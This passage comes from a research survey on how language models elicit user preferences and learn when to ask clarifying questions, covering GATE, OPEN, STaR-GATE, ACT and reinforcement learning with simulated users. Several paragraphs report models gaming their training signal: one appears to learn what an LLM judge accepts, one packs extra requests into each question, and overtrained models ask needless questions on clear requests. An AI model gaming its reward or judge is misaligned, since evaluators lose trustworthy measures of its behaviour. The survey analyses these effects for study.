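Participants also overestimated how well they had described their preferences. Their average rating of how well they had covered them fell from 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test articles to 3.9 afterwards, and from 5.4 to 4.8 for the moral question. Most found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and they found labelling examples and answering yes-or-no questions easier.

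### Checking the experiment

Questions about preferences are useful only if people differ. If everyone liked the same articles, GPT-4 could predict their choices without asking. Li and colleagues therefore calculated the entropy of the participants' answers to each test case. It averaged 0.77 bits, about what a 77 to 23 split would give. Participants agreed almost completely on some cases but were divided on many others, so GPT-4 had much to learn by asking.

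Li and colleagues also tested whether simulated users could replace the participants. They had GPT-4 answer the questions in the role of an invented person, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons or someone who follows Kant's ethics. The methods that worked well with simulated users generally also worked well with people for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral question. They suggest that a short description of a person may be too simple to capture how people reason about morality. They compared only a few methods on each task, so even the good matches are limited evidence that simulated users can replace real ones.

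GPT-4 and the simulated users based on it are now old. But the conference version reports that Mixtral, an open model, performed about as well as GPT-4 in the settings tested, so GATE's benefits don't seem to depend on one particular model.

### Tracking how much each preference matters

GATE leaves GPT-4 to work out from a transcript what the user cares about and how much. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, give the second part of this job to a statistical model. Their method, OPEN, works as follows:

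1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. The statistical model assigns the user a range of possible weights for each feature, where a positive weight means the user likes it. The range is wider for features that GPT-4 ranked as more important.
3. It considers pairs of options with two features each and selects the pair with the highest expected information gain.
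4. GPT-4 turns this pair into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option.
5. The user picks an option, and the statistical model updates the weights.
6. To predict a choice between two real articles, GPT-4 identifies the features of each article, and the statistical model uses the weights to estimate which one the user would prefer.

The score of an option is the sum of the weights of its features. OPEN assumes that the probability of choosing option A over option B is

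1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so a difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Suppose a travel assistant assigns a 50% probability to a user caring only about avoiding stopovers and 50% to the user caring only about low fares. Whichever matters has a weight of 2, and the other has a weight of 0. The user then picks an expensive nonstop flight over a cheap one with a stopover. Someone who cares about stopovers would make this choice 88% of the time, and someone who cares about fares would make it 12% of the time. The probability that the user cares about stopovers therefore rises from 50% to 88%.

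OPEN does the same calculation with many sets of weights, which Handa and colleagues call personas. Ten features taken two at a time give 45 possible options, which can be paired in 990 ways. OPEN can compare these pairs with ordinary arithmetic, whereas the method from Kobalczyk and colleagues needs many model calls for each question.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on news articles, with 39 to 48 people in each version of the experiment. As in the GATE study, participants answered questions for five minutes. They then made 15 choices, each between two *New York Times* articles. The main measure was how much and how quickly the predictions became more accurate.

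Given the same answers, OPEN's statistical model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. OPEN also chose better pairs to compare than GPT-4 did when the statistical model made the predictions for both. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open questions worked far better than either kind of comparison. This suggests a designer should choose the type of question and the method of prediction together. A language model can use a long answer about someone's hobbies, whereas OPEN's statistical model can use only a choice between two options.

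Overall, OPEN did better than GPT-4 with open questions, the GATE method that had worked best for articles. The size of this advantage can't be compared with the size of GATE's advantage over written prompts, because the studies used different articles and measures. Handa and colleagues didn't test written prompts, so their study doesn't replicate GATE's advantage over them.

The study supports GATE's finding that people describe their own preferences poorly. Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted their choices much less accurately than the weights OPEN had learned. A ranking also doesn't show how much more one feature matters than another. A traveller may know that avoiding stopovers matters more to them than a low fare, but not whether avoiding one is worth $50 or $300. Comparing two specific flights is easier and gives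 the assistant some evidence about the amount.

Language models themselves may have trouble with such trade-offs. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) reports that a model was less accurate at predicting a person's choice when the answer depended on numerical trade-offs or several attributes, but that accuracy rose to over 80% in a pilot with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Current models may therefore need less help from a separate statistical model than GPT-4 did.

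OPEN's main weakness is that GPT-4 chooses the ten features before the user says anything. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone who likes articles about tennis may want tournament news or advice on improving their serve. If the only relevant feature is "discusses tennis", no comparison can separate these interests, though an open question might. Handa and colleagues suggest letting the system add features during the conversation. Wang et al. (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, avoid a fixed list. They fine-tune a language model to predict answers a person hasn't given yet, and choose questions that reduce the model's uncertainty about those answers.

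### When the user has no preference yet

GATE and OPEN work best when the user already has a preference, even if they can't describe it well. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that people often don't know enough to have a preference. Someone buying their first hiking boots can't say how deep the lugs on the soles should be if they don't know what lugs are or that lug depth affects which ground is safe to walk on.

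Saracay and colleagues use a classification from economics to describe how an assistant should help with different product features. For *search features*, such as price and size, people already know what they want, so the assistant can just ask. For *experience features*, people need to see examples before they can decide. For *credence features*, such as the choice between viscose and lyocell fabric, they need an explanation first.

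To test this, they asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, including the neckline and the material. Participants could answer each question directly or ask for examples or a technical explanation first. Nobody answered all ten questions directly. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation.

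These percentages show that examples and explanations help people answer, but not that the answers are reliable. The study counted any non-empty reply as a preference, and participants didn't go on to choose a sweater, so we don't know whether they would have followed their stated preferences. Participants needed help with different features, which suggests that an assistant could offer "show me examples" and "explain this" as options beside each question, as the study did, rather than rely on one fixed list of things to explain.

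Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a shopping benchmark in which simulated users start with few preferences and form more only when the assistant gives the right kind of help. The assistant has up to five turns of conversation before it recommends five items, and the user picks one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start. When it had to draw them out, the user ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time, and none of the five models tested exceeded 56% in that condition.

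The low scores partly result from how the simulated users work. A clothes shopper in CoShop starts with preferences on about 4 of 37 features on average, and needs to see examples before forming a preference on most of the others. Every simulated shopper needs an example for waterproofing, although many real people could say straight away whether they want a waterproof coat. The benchmark is too easy in another respect, because one example or explanation is always enough and the user never changes their mind. CoShop therefore shows that models often fail to offer examples and explanations when users need them, but not how often real shoppers need them.

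### Whether questioning changes preferences

Examples and explanations that help people form a preference could also influence which preference they form. A traveller who sees several comfortable nonstop flights before being asked about stopovers might answer differently from one who sees several cheap connecting flights.

Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had shifted people's preferences in the GATE experiment. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said "yes" after answering the questions with the share who did so after writing a prompt. The shares were similar, so they concluded that the questions had not changed people's preferences.

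This check would detect a large shift in one direction but could miss other shifts. Only 26 to 30 people wrote prompts for each task, so each of their percentages has a margin of error of up to about 19 points. The check also compares groups, so if the questions made some people stricter and others more lenient, the changes could cancel out. Writing a prompt may itself affect people's preferences, since they spend several minutes considering them.

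*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an attempt to influence people's answers by changing only the wording of a question. Participants compared stretches of an agent's behavior, as people do when they provide data for preference training. Participants whose question encouraged them to judge by the reward the agent had collected made choices that fitted this rule slightly better than those who saw a neutral question. This doesn't contradict the GATE result, because the wording was designed to have an effect and the effect was small. But it means a designer can't assume that a question's wording is harmless.

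It is also unclear how long stated preferences last. Participants in both the GATE and OPEN studies judged the test cases straight after the questions, while a travel assistant might use the same answers for months. A developer could test for both problems by randomly giving users different examples or wordings, then comparing what they choose on later trips. If choices differ between the groups, the questions have influenced them. The assistant should give users' earlier answers less weight, or ask again, if their choices no longer match those answers.

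## Training on example dialogues and preferences

Most of the methods described so far add prompts, samples or calculations to a model that would otherwise guess. Training can instead change what the model does by default. The simplest approach is supervised fine-tuning on dialogues in which the assistant asks a good question and uses the answer. In preference training, whether the model learns to ask or to guess depends largely on how raters choose the better reply.

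### Why ordinary ratings favour the guess

Suppose three raters compare two replies, one that confirms a booking to California and one that asks "California or Costa Rica?" Ana and Ben mean California, and Carla means Costa Rica. If they rate only the reply in front of them, the booking wins 2 to 1, for the same reason as in the earlier example with ten raters.

If each rater answers the question and sees the booking that follows, asking wins by 3 to 2, because it gets all three raters the right ticket, while booking immediately does so only for Ana and Ben.

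Keeping all three votes instead of only the majority's choice wouldn't correct the first result. Developers often use ratings to train a *reward model*, which gives each reply a score. A standard version relates scores to votes with the same formula OPEN uses for a user's choices, so a 2 to 1 vote puts the booking ahead by log 2, or about 0.69. The lead is smaller than if only the majority's choice were kept, but an assistant trained to earn the highest score still learns to book.

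Real raters often split like this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections of human ratings and found that raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. When they looked at samples of these disagreements, about a fifth involved replies that followed different valid readings of the prompt. For example, when a user told the model to pretend to be a database server, one reply described the server and another displayed its command prompt. (Differences in length were a more common cause.)

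Reward models trained on these ratings favoured one reply about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even if the training data included every rater's label. Language models used as judges also showed a clear preference when raters disagreed, and sometimes unfairly penalized a reply for asking for clarification. Replacing human raters with a model therefore doesn't remove the bias towards guessing.

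### Labels from the next turn

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed judging a reply by how the conversation goes one turn later, tested the idea on factual questions. They simulated one user for each answer that human annotators had given to a question. After fine-tuning a model on clarifying questions written by GPT-4, they built the preference labels as follows:

1. The fine-tuned model writes six candidate clarifying questions.
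2. For each candidate, every simulated user gives a reply that fits the answer they expect.
3. A second model uses each reply to answer the original question.
4. The candidate's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. A direct answer gets a score in the same way, and wins if there is a tie.

The tie rule gives the model examples of when not to ask. If Ana, Ben and Carla had all meant California, both replies would have served everyone, and the booking would have won. But the rule penalizes a question only when there is a tie. If 99 users in 100 meant California, asking would still win by 100 to 99. The method also creates one user per answer, so it treats the two readings as equally common even when one is much rarer.

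A developer could compare the value of the outcomes instead. With the earlier invented figures, asking is worth an average of 9 to the three raters, which is more than the non-refundable booking (0) but less than the changeable one (9.3). Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a related safeguard in their version of Reflection-DPO, the fine-tuned method they compared with REVOIR. Their version only includes a pair that favours asking if the question makes the correct answer more likely by at least a set amount.

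Zhang and colleagues then trained on the labels with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts the model without a separate reward model. For each pair, it minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × (log [p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)] − log [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)]))

Here p is the probability the model now gives to a reply, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x). A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the question and halves the probability of the booking, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

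The fine-tuning data had 8,000 requests with clarifying questions, half based on answers from human annotators and half on answers sampled from Llama 2. The test used 1,960 AmbigQA questions, and GPT-4 simulated the user. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of the system's answers that were expected with the share of the expected answers it gave.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
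|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, questions ranked by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, questions ranked by the answers they led to | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Ask or answer, ranked by the answers they led to | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

*F1 on all test questions, from Zhang and colleagues.*

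Ranking questions by their outcome beat the ordinary reward model by 4 to 6 points. The advantage was larger on clear questions (about 7 points) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5 points), even though clear questions need no clarification. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 could see the expected answer when it played the user. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still include hints. Real users who don't know the answer can't give such hints, so part of the gain may not carry over to them.

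The model that could choose between asking and answering learned little about when to ask. The Llama 2 version answered 44% of the questions directly. Its choices matched the human labels for ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate, and its F1 was 0.9 points higher. This method mainly teaches models what to ask. It also needs a set of acceptable answers for each request, which is easier to collect for trivia questions than for requests like planning a trip.

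### Selecting the most useful dialogues

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, apply a similar idea to open-ended requests, such as "What must I do to prepare for a job interview?" Their method builds on GATE's questions about preferences, but trains the model to ask better ones. It repeats this loop:

1. A language model, the role-player, receives a hidden persona. One persona is Zara, an astrophysicist who works in the Andes and likes sailing.
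2. GPT-4 reads the persona and writes a reference answer tailored to it. This happens once for each combination of persona and request.
3. The model in training, the questioner, holds ten conversations with the role-player without seeing the persona.
4. The original model calculates how likely the reference answer is after each conversation, and the method keeps the conversation that makes it most likely.
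5. The questioner writes its own answer at the end of that conversation. Fine-tuning starts again from the original model, using the selected questions and this answer.

The goal is to maximize the average, over all requests and personas, of

log p₀(reference answer | request, conversation)

where p₀ is the probability according to the original model. If the reference answer tells Zara to practise explaining her research simply, it becomes more likely after a conversation in which she says she struggles to do so.

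Training used 500 requests and 100 personas written by GPT-4, so nobody had to label any dialogues. Mistral 7B was trained to ask the questions. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred its final answers to those of the original model, which had also asked questions, in 72% of about 300 comparisons. When less capable models than the one used in training played the user, the best rates were 65% and 62%. GPT-4 was asked to pick the answer that better fitted the user's background and preferences, which may favour answers that mention personal details whether or not they are useful.

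The researchers also changed what they trained on and which model wrote the final answer:

| Version | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|
| Train on questions and the model's own answers | 72% after two rounds |
| Train on questions only | Less often as training continued |
| Train on questions and reference answers | Less often at first, then 50% |
| Trained model asks, original model answers | 57% after two rounds, 50% after three |

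*Results from Andukuri and colleagues.*

A model trained only on examples of asking questions loses the ability to give answers. In one test, a user named Zara described her work and what she wanted to emphasize in an interview, and the model replied with two more questions and no advice.

Training on the reference answers teaches a model to make up personal details. GPT-4 wrote those answers with access to the whole persona, so they contain facts that the role-player never mentioned. One model trained on them told Zara to rehearse with her "pet python, Nimbus", which she doesn't have. Training on the questioner's own answers avoids this problem because the questioner writes them from the conversation alone.

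The last row suggests that better questions account for only part of the improvement and the model also had to learn to use the replies. The training objective would not have shown either problem clearly. Training on reference answers made those answers slightly more likely than the full method did, but the model's own answers were no better than the original model's. Developers should therefore compare final answers as well as the score that training optimizes.

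STaR-GATE trains a model on what to ask, but not on when to ask. Its prompt forbids the questioner from answering the request, and each conversation lasts one to three exchanges, chosen at random. So even a user who asks how to contact their member of Congress would have to answer questions about themselves.

### Contrasting asking with answering

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) train a model to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering directly. Their method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), starts with example dialogues in which every assistant turn counts as either asking or answering. Each training pair has one reply of each kind, one preferred and the other rejected. In one dialogue, a user asks for a company's total liabilities, and the accompanying table lists $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018. The preferred reply is "Which year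 are you asking about?", and the rejected reply, written by another language model, answers without asking. If the request is clear, the preferred reply is the answer and the rejected one is a question.

These pairs alone may be too easy, because the model in training might never have written the rejected reply. ACT therefore updates them as training continues:

1. The model writes its own reply at the same point in the dialogue.
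2. A classifier checks whether the reply asks or answers. If this is the wrong action, the reply becomes the rejected side of the pair.
3. If the action is right, a simulated user responds to any question, and the dialogue continues until the model answers.
4. If the final answer is close enough to the correct one, the model's dialogue becomes the preferred side. Otherwise it becomes the rejected side.
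5. DPO trains the model on the updated pair.

ACT thus rewards the model for choosing the right action and for ending with the right answer. The table compares it with other training methods on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. "Ordinary DPO" trains the model to prefer a stronger model's reply over a weaker model's, whether or not either reply asks a question. The timing score gives equal weight to asking and answering because ambiguous requests are rare.

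| Training dialogues | Method | Timing of questions | Final answer, all requests | Final answer after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Fine-tuning | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| 50 | Ordinary DPO | 59.4 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| 50 | ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |
| 250 | Fine-tuning | 86.9 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| 250 | Ordinary DPO | 87.7 | 62.5 | 57.4 |
| 250 | ACT | 89.6 | 65.7 | 62.0 |

*Scores out of 100 for Zephyr 7B, from Chen and colleagues.*

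With 50 dialogues, ACT greatly improved both the timing of questions and the answers that followed. But it raised the overall score by less than a point, because most requests needed no question. With 250 dialogues, the difference between ACT and fine-tuning was much smaller.

With 50 dialogues, ACT's timing score fell only from 82.2 to 81.4 when training no longer simulated each dialogue to the end, but its score for answers after a question fell from 57.2 to 50.1. The simulation therefore mainly teaches the model to use the user's reply to its question. When the model also stopped writing its own responses during training, the two scores fell to 74.8 and 40.5.

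The results on the other two tasks were less consistent. On questions about short passages, ACT gave the best final answers of the training methods but never scored above 53.3 for timing. Ordinary DPO with 250 dialogues scored 46.8 for timing on this task, while choosing the right action 88% of the time. If 88% of the requests were clear, a model that never asked a question would get the same two scores. A model can therefore have high overall accuracy without ever asking for clarification.

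On database requests, ACT produced the right result 43.6% of the time after training on 50 dialogues, compared with 21.9% for fine-tuning. With 250 dialogues, the difference was only 1.3 points. Fine-tuning on all 14,000 dialogues reached 63.1%, well above ACT's result with 250, so ACT is most useful when dialogues are scarce.

ACT teaches a model when to ask and what to ask, but it relies on the labels for both. Chen and colleagues warn that if annotators asked unnecessary questions, the model will learn to ask them too.

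### Later comparisons

These 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models were small and have since been replaced. But *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying behavior as still scarce in practice.

Later studies disagree about how much a model can learn by imitation. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on clarification dialogues and found that it never asked a question on PACIFIC. It learned to ask only after reinforcement learning rewarded questions about ambiguous requests and penalized questions about clear ones. They call the complete method CIGAsk. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) found in preliminary tests that fine-tuning generalized poorly, and they also chose reinforcement learning.

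In contrast, *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) reports that fine-tuning quickly taught a model when to ask on the PACIFIC dataset. The model's final answers remained much weaker, even when it had correctly chosen whether to ask or answer. Khebour and Krishnaswamy found that fine-tuning beat two reinforcement learning methods at working out which object a user meant. On requests that needed two questions, the fine-tuned model asked the right number and then answered correctly 86% of the time, compared with 66% and 62% for the other two. Imitation can therefore teach a model when to ask, but it isn't guaranteed to.

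CIGAsk scored 79.5 on PACIFIC. Li, Wu and Meng list ACT's score of 68.1 for context, but the comparison can't show which method is better because CIGAsk used a newer model and was trained on 15,087 examples, while ACT was trained on 250 dialogues. The 68.1 is also for single replies, and ACT scored 65.7 when Chen and colleagues followed each dialogue to its end.

Example dialogues can also improve a prompt without changing the model. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) uses 600 conversations with GPT-5.4, half from a version that favoured answering and half from one that favoured asking. An automated review turned recurring mistakes in the conversations that left the simulated user dissatisfied into instructions on when to ask and how precisely. The resulting prompt did best on all three benchmarks, but the conversations came from the same benchmarks, so it may not work as well on other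 requests.

### Signs that training has gone wrong

An overtrained model asks about clear requests. CIGAsk asked clarifying questions for 87% of ambiguous requests on PACIFIC, but also for 26% of clear ones. If 16% of requests are ambiguous, as in its training data, 100 requests would lead to about 14 useful questions and 22 unnecessary ones. *It Depends* (2025) describes a model that made users work harder on clear requests after DPO, and recommends adding more clear examples to the training data. Developers should report the rate of questions on clear requests separately, because it can't be inferred from the rate on ambiguous requests.

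Stock questions are another sign. The published conversations with Zara include three models trained in different ways, and all three began by asking "Could you tell me about your" background or experience, then made several more requests for information. Broad questions like this nearly always reveal something, and STaR-GATE's objective doesn't penalize the effort of answering them. A developer can detect stock questions by checking how often the same wording appears across unrelated requests. *LHAW* (2026), a test set of underspecified long tasks, also flags repeated questions and questions about information already in the request. Zhao and colleagues count the conversations in which a model keeps asking after it has everything it needs.

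The most serious sign of a problem is a model that ignores the answers to its questions. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), people answered a model's clarifying questions about which item a description referred to. The answers made the model more confident but, in most conditions, slightly less accurate. A simple test is to give the assistant different answers to the same question. If it books the same flight whether the user says "California" or "Costa Rica", it has learned to ask questions but not to use the answers.

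## Reinforcement learning with simulated users

In reinforcement learning, the model has many conversations with a simulated user, each scored on how it turned out, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. This requires only a way to score conversations, whereas imitation requires dialogues with good questions in them and preference training requires pairs of replies with one marked as better. STaR-GATE and ACT also use simulated conversations, but only to select dialogues for imitation or preference training.

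### The training loop

A conversation is hard to score unless someone knows what the user wanted. Many methods get around this by starting from a complete specification and hiding part of it:

1. A language model splits the specification into separate details.
2. The method hides some of them, and a model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request.
3. The model in training reads the request, questions a simulated user who can see the whole specification, and then does the task.
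4. A judge, usually another language model, checks how many of the hidden details the result gets right.
5. The model repeats steps 3 and 4 several times for the same request, and training reinforces the conversations that scored above the group's average.

For a flight, the specification might be "San Jose, Costa Rica, Friday evening, aisle seat", with the country and the time of day hidden.

Suppose a request has ten hidden details, and four conversations about it recover 2, 4, 5 and 9 of them. The rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, with an average of 0.5. The *advantage* of each conversation is its reward minus this average, which gives −0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0.4. Training then takes a small step that increases

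sum over conversations of (advantage × log probability of everything the model wrote)

This makes the questions in the last conversation more likely and those in the first two less likely, while the third has no effect. Comparing conversations about the same request also removes credit for easy guesses. If all four conversations correctly assumed that the flight was for one person, that guess would raise the average as much as each reward.

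The usual version of this method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here the standard deviation is 0.25, so the best conversation has an advantage of 1.57 instead of 0.4. Dividing makes small differences in reward count for more. In a group that recovered 5, 5, 5 and 6 details, the best conversation is only 0.075 above average, but its advantage after division is 1.73, which is higher than the 1.57 for the conversation that recovered nine details.

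Either way, everything the model wrote in a conversation gets the same credit. If the conversation that recovered nine details included one pointless question, training would make that question more likely too. These errors should average out over enough conversations, but this can take a lot of training.

### Recovering what the request left out

Pranav M R and colleagues used this loop, without the division by the standard deviation, to train a model that helps people describe pictures. Their specifications were detailed captions people had written for photographs. For a photo of a road sign, the request included a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole but left out eight details, such as the black horse and buggy on the sign. After asking its questions, the model wrote a full description for an image generator, and the judge checked the description with yes-or-no questions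 such as "Is the background a blue sky?"

The number of hidden details varied at random from 1 to 15. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 290 requests and tested it on 78 others. Each training step used eight requests, with 32 conversations about each. During training, the model had to ask exactly as many questions as there were hidden details, so it could in principle recover them all.

One version of the model trained with a patient simulated user who answered every question, and the other with an impatient one who stopped at a random point, on average after about two-thirds of the questions.

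| Test condition | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| Fixed number of questions, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Fixed number of questions, impatient user | about 28% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Model decides when to stop, patient user | about 12% | about 70% | about 63% |
| Model decides when to stop, impatient user | about 13% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

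*Share of hidden details recovered, from Pranav M R and colleagues. "About" marks values worked out from the gains and declines they report.*

With a fixed number of questions and a patient user, training raised recovery from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the models could not ask questions, the one trained with patient users recovered no more than the untrained one, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

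Letting the model decide when to stop asking questions lowered recovery by 7 to 13 points compared with a fixed number of questions. The trained models usually stopped too soon, even though they could now ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details. This is not very surprising, because they never made this decision during training. The untrained model rarely asked anything when it had the choice, and recovered about as little as it did without questions.

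The reward counts every hidden detail equally, so it can't teach a model to ask about the table when the breakfast picture is for a furniture catalogue and about the food when it is for a cookbook. The researchers also scored the results with importance weights that a model had assigned to each detail, and the ranking of the conditions stayed the same. These weights estimate how much each detail affects the picture, so they don't reflect its purpose either.

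Training also made the questions 22 to 37 words longer on average, and the answers 7 to 10 words longer. The loop limits the number of questions but doesn't limit or penalize their length, so a longer question that draws out more details earns a higher reward.

Pranav M R and colleagues checked whether the model was exploiting the simulated user. When talking to the version trained with patient users, the simulated user volunteered only 1% of the hidden details it revealed. But 81% came after a question that named a topic, such as the background, without naming the specific property. Nearly a third of the answers revealed two or more hidden details, although the simulated user was instructed to give one at a time. As the researchers conclude, the model was asking for the details it learned, but some of the improvement came from fitting more into each question.

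### Testing the trained model on people

Real users might not put up with longer questions, so the researchers also ran a preregistered study, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting the data. Seventy-six people completed six sessions each, or 456 in total, half with the trained model and half with the untrained one. In each session, the participant looked at a photograph and wrote a request for an image like it. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, and the participant could stop at any time and have the image made. A bonus rewarded close matches. The researchers relaxed one preregistered exclusion rule on session length from 30 minutes to 25, which affected three people.

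| Average per session | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Tokens the model generated | 5,563 | 2,698 |
| Gain in similarity, text | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

*From Pranav M R and colleagues. The gains compare the result after the questions with the participant's first request. They use a similarity score on which identical texts or images get 1.*

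People answered about two fewer questions with the trained model and got closer matches. Adjusted for the photograph and the number of questions, the trained model's advantage was 0.034 for the text and 0.014 for the image, both statistically significant. The advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions and was not significant when they answered one or none, which again suggests that the advantage came from the conversation.

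These gains are small relative to the scale, and nobody rated the images, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice the difference. The time saved is also hard to interpret, because the untrained model generated twice as many tokens, mostly in hidden reasoning, and some of the 94 seconds may have been spent waiting for it.

Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped sooner because they felt they had communicated enough. They may instead have stopped because the questions were more tiring. The trained model tended to ask broad questions such as "What should be included in the foreground", while the untrained model asked narrower ones such as "What color are the lanterns?" The study didn't measure how much effort people felt they were making.

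Broad questions suit this task because participants had the photograph in front of them and could describe any part of it. Someone with only a vague idea of the picture might find "What should be included in the foreground?" as hard to answer as the original request was to write. The trained model's questions also resemble the stock questions that can be a sign of overtraining. The study compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so it can't show whether an instruction to ask broad questions would have worked as well. Both models kept asking until the participant stopped them, so the study tested the content of their questions but not their ability to decide when to ask.

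### What the reward measures

Recovered details are only one possible reward, and others teach a model different habits.

| Method | What earns reward | What a question costs |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered details | Share of hidden details in the result | Nothing, but the number is fixed |
| CollabLLM | Success, efficiency and engagement over the conversation | Counted through efficiency |
| AskBench | Questions about missing facts, and a correct answer | Nothing, if it targets a missing fact |
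| BACE | A correct answer | 0.1 |

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores the conversation as a whole. As Pranav M R and colleagues describe it, the reward for a reply depends on simulated future turns and combines task success with efficiency and engagement. A question therefore earns reward only if it improves the rest of the conversation. This works for tasks such as writing an essay, which have no list of hidden facts. The designer has to choose how much weight to give each part of the reward, since an extra question may increase engagement but reduce efficiency.

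AskBench, from Zhao and colleagues, gives more specific feedback. It takes exam-style questions, removes facts that affect the answer, and keeps a checklist of what is missing. In one example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. The judge reads each message from the model and assigns a reward:

| What the model does | Reward |
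|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing facts | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Gives a correct answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Still asks on the last turn | −2.0 |

Each question gets its own score, so a useless question doesn't get credit because the rest of the conversation went well. But asking about one missing fact out of five earns 0.8 and asking about all five earns only 1.0, so the model gains little by asking for everything it needs at once. The table has no reward for immediately answering a request that is already clear.

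After training, Qwen2.5 7B answered 61.5% of the incomplete questions correctly, up from 33.2%. Among the conversations that reached an answer, it obtained every missing fact before answering in 68%, up from 21%. It asked an unnecessary question after obtaining those facts in only 3% of cases. On a separate set of tasks for AI agents, it asked questions on 94% of vague tasks, up from 65%, but the share of clear tasks it handled without a question fell from 100% to 62.5%. All the reported rates for clear tasks are multiples of one-eighth, so there were probably only eight of them, but one would expect this reward to cause such a fall.

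The accuracy figures also call for caution because the same language model judged the answers in training and in the test. A second version, trained to correct false claims in questions, scored 99.2% on ordinary medical exam questions with nothing missing. It scored 65.3% before training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model, scored 94.3%. Learning to correct users doesn't seem enough to explain the 99.2% score, and the model may have learned what the judge accepts. However, Zhao and colleagues report that other judges largely agreed about which final answers were correct.

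In BACE, from Khebour and Krishnaswamy, a model must work out which object in a shop a user means, given a list of candidates. It can ask up to three questions. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and each question reduces the reward by 0.1. To evaluate whether the model stops asking at the right time, the researchers also calculate how many questions an ideal questioner would need, but they don't use this number in the reward.

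In BACE, a fine-tuned model with fixed weights drafts one question and one answer at each turn. Reinforcement learning trains only a separate component that chooses between them, using the list of candidates still possible after the user's replies. Learning when to ask therefore can't worsen how the model words its questions.

Reinforcement learning with BACE added very little to fine-tuning. In cases that needed two questions, BACE asked exactly two and then answered correctly 85% of the time, about the same as the fine-tuned model alone. In the 48 cases that needed three or more, it asked the right number and then answered correctly in 27, compared with 23 for the fine-tuned model. Its average reward was 0.940, compared with 0.938 for the fine-tuned model. GRPO, one of the two methods that did worse than fine-tuning in the earlier comparison, almost stopped asking a second question in one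 of its five training runs.

The small penalty for asking a question explains much of what BACE learned. If the model gives its best guess probability p of being right, guessing has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, while asking one question that identifies the right candidate yields 0.9. Guessing is better only when p is above 0.95. With two equally likely jackets, guessing has an expected reward of 0, so the model should always ask. Over 99% of BACE's decisions followed the rule "ask while more than one candidate is left". The test shows that BACE can learn this rule from rewards alone. Showing whether it can also learn when to guess instead of asking would require a much larger penalty or candidates with very unequal probabilities.

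### Simulated users who behave like real ones

BACE simulates the user with a fixed script that always answers correctly. Most other studies prompt a language model to play the user, and these simulated users tend to be cooperative, clear and predictable. An assistant trained only with them may learn behaviour that doesn't work with real people.

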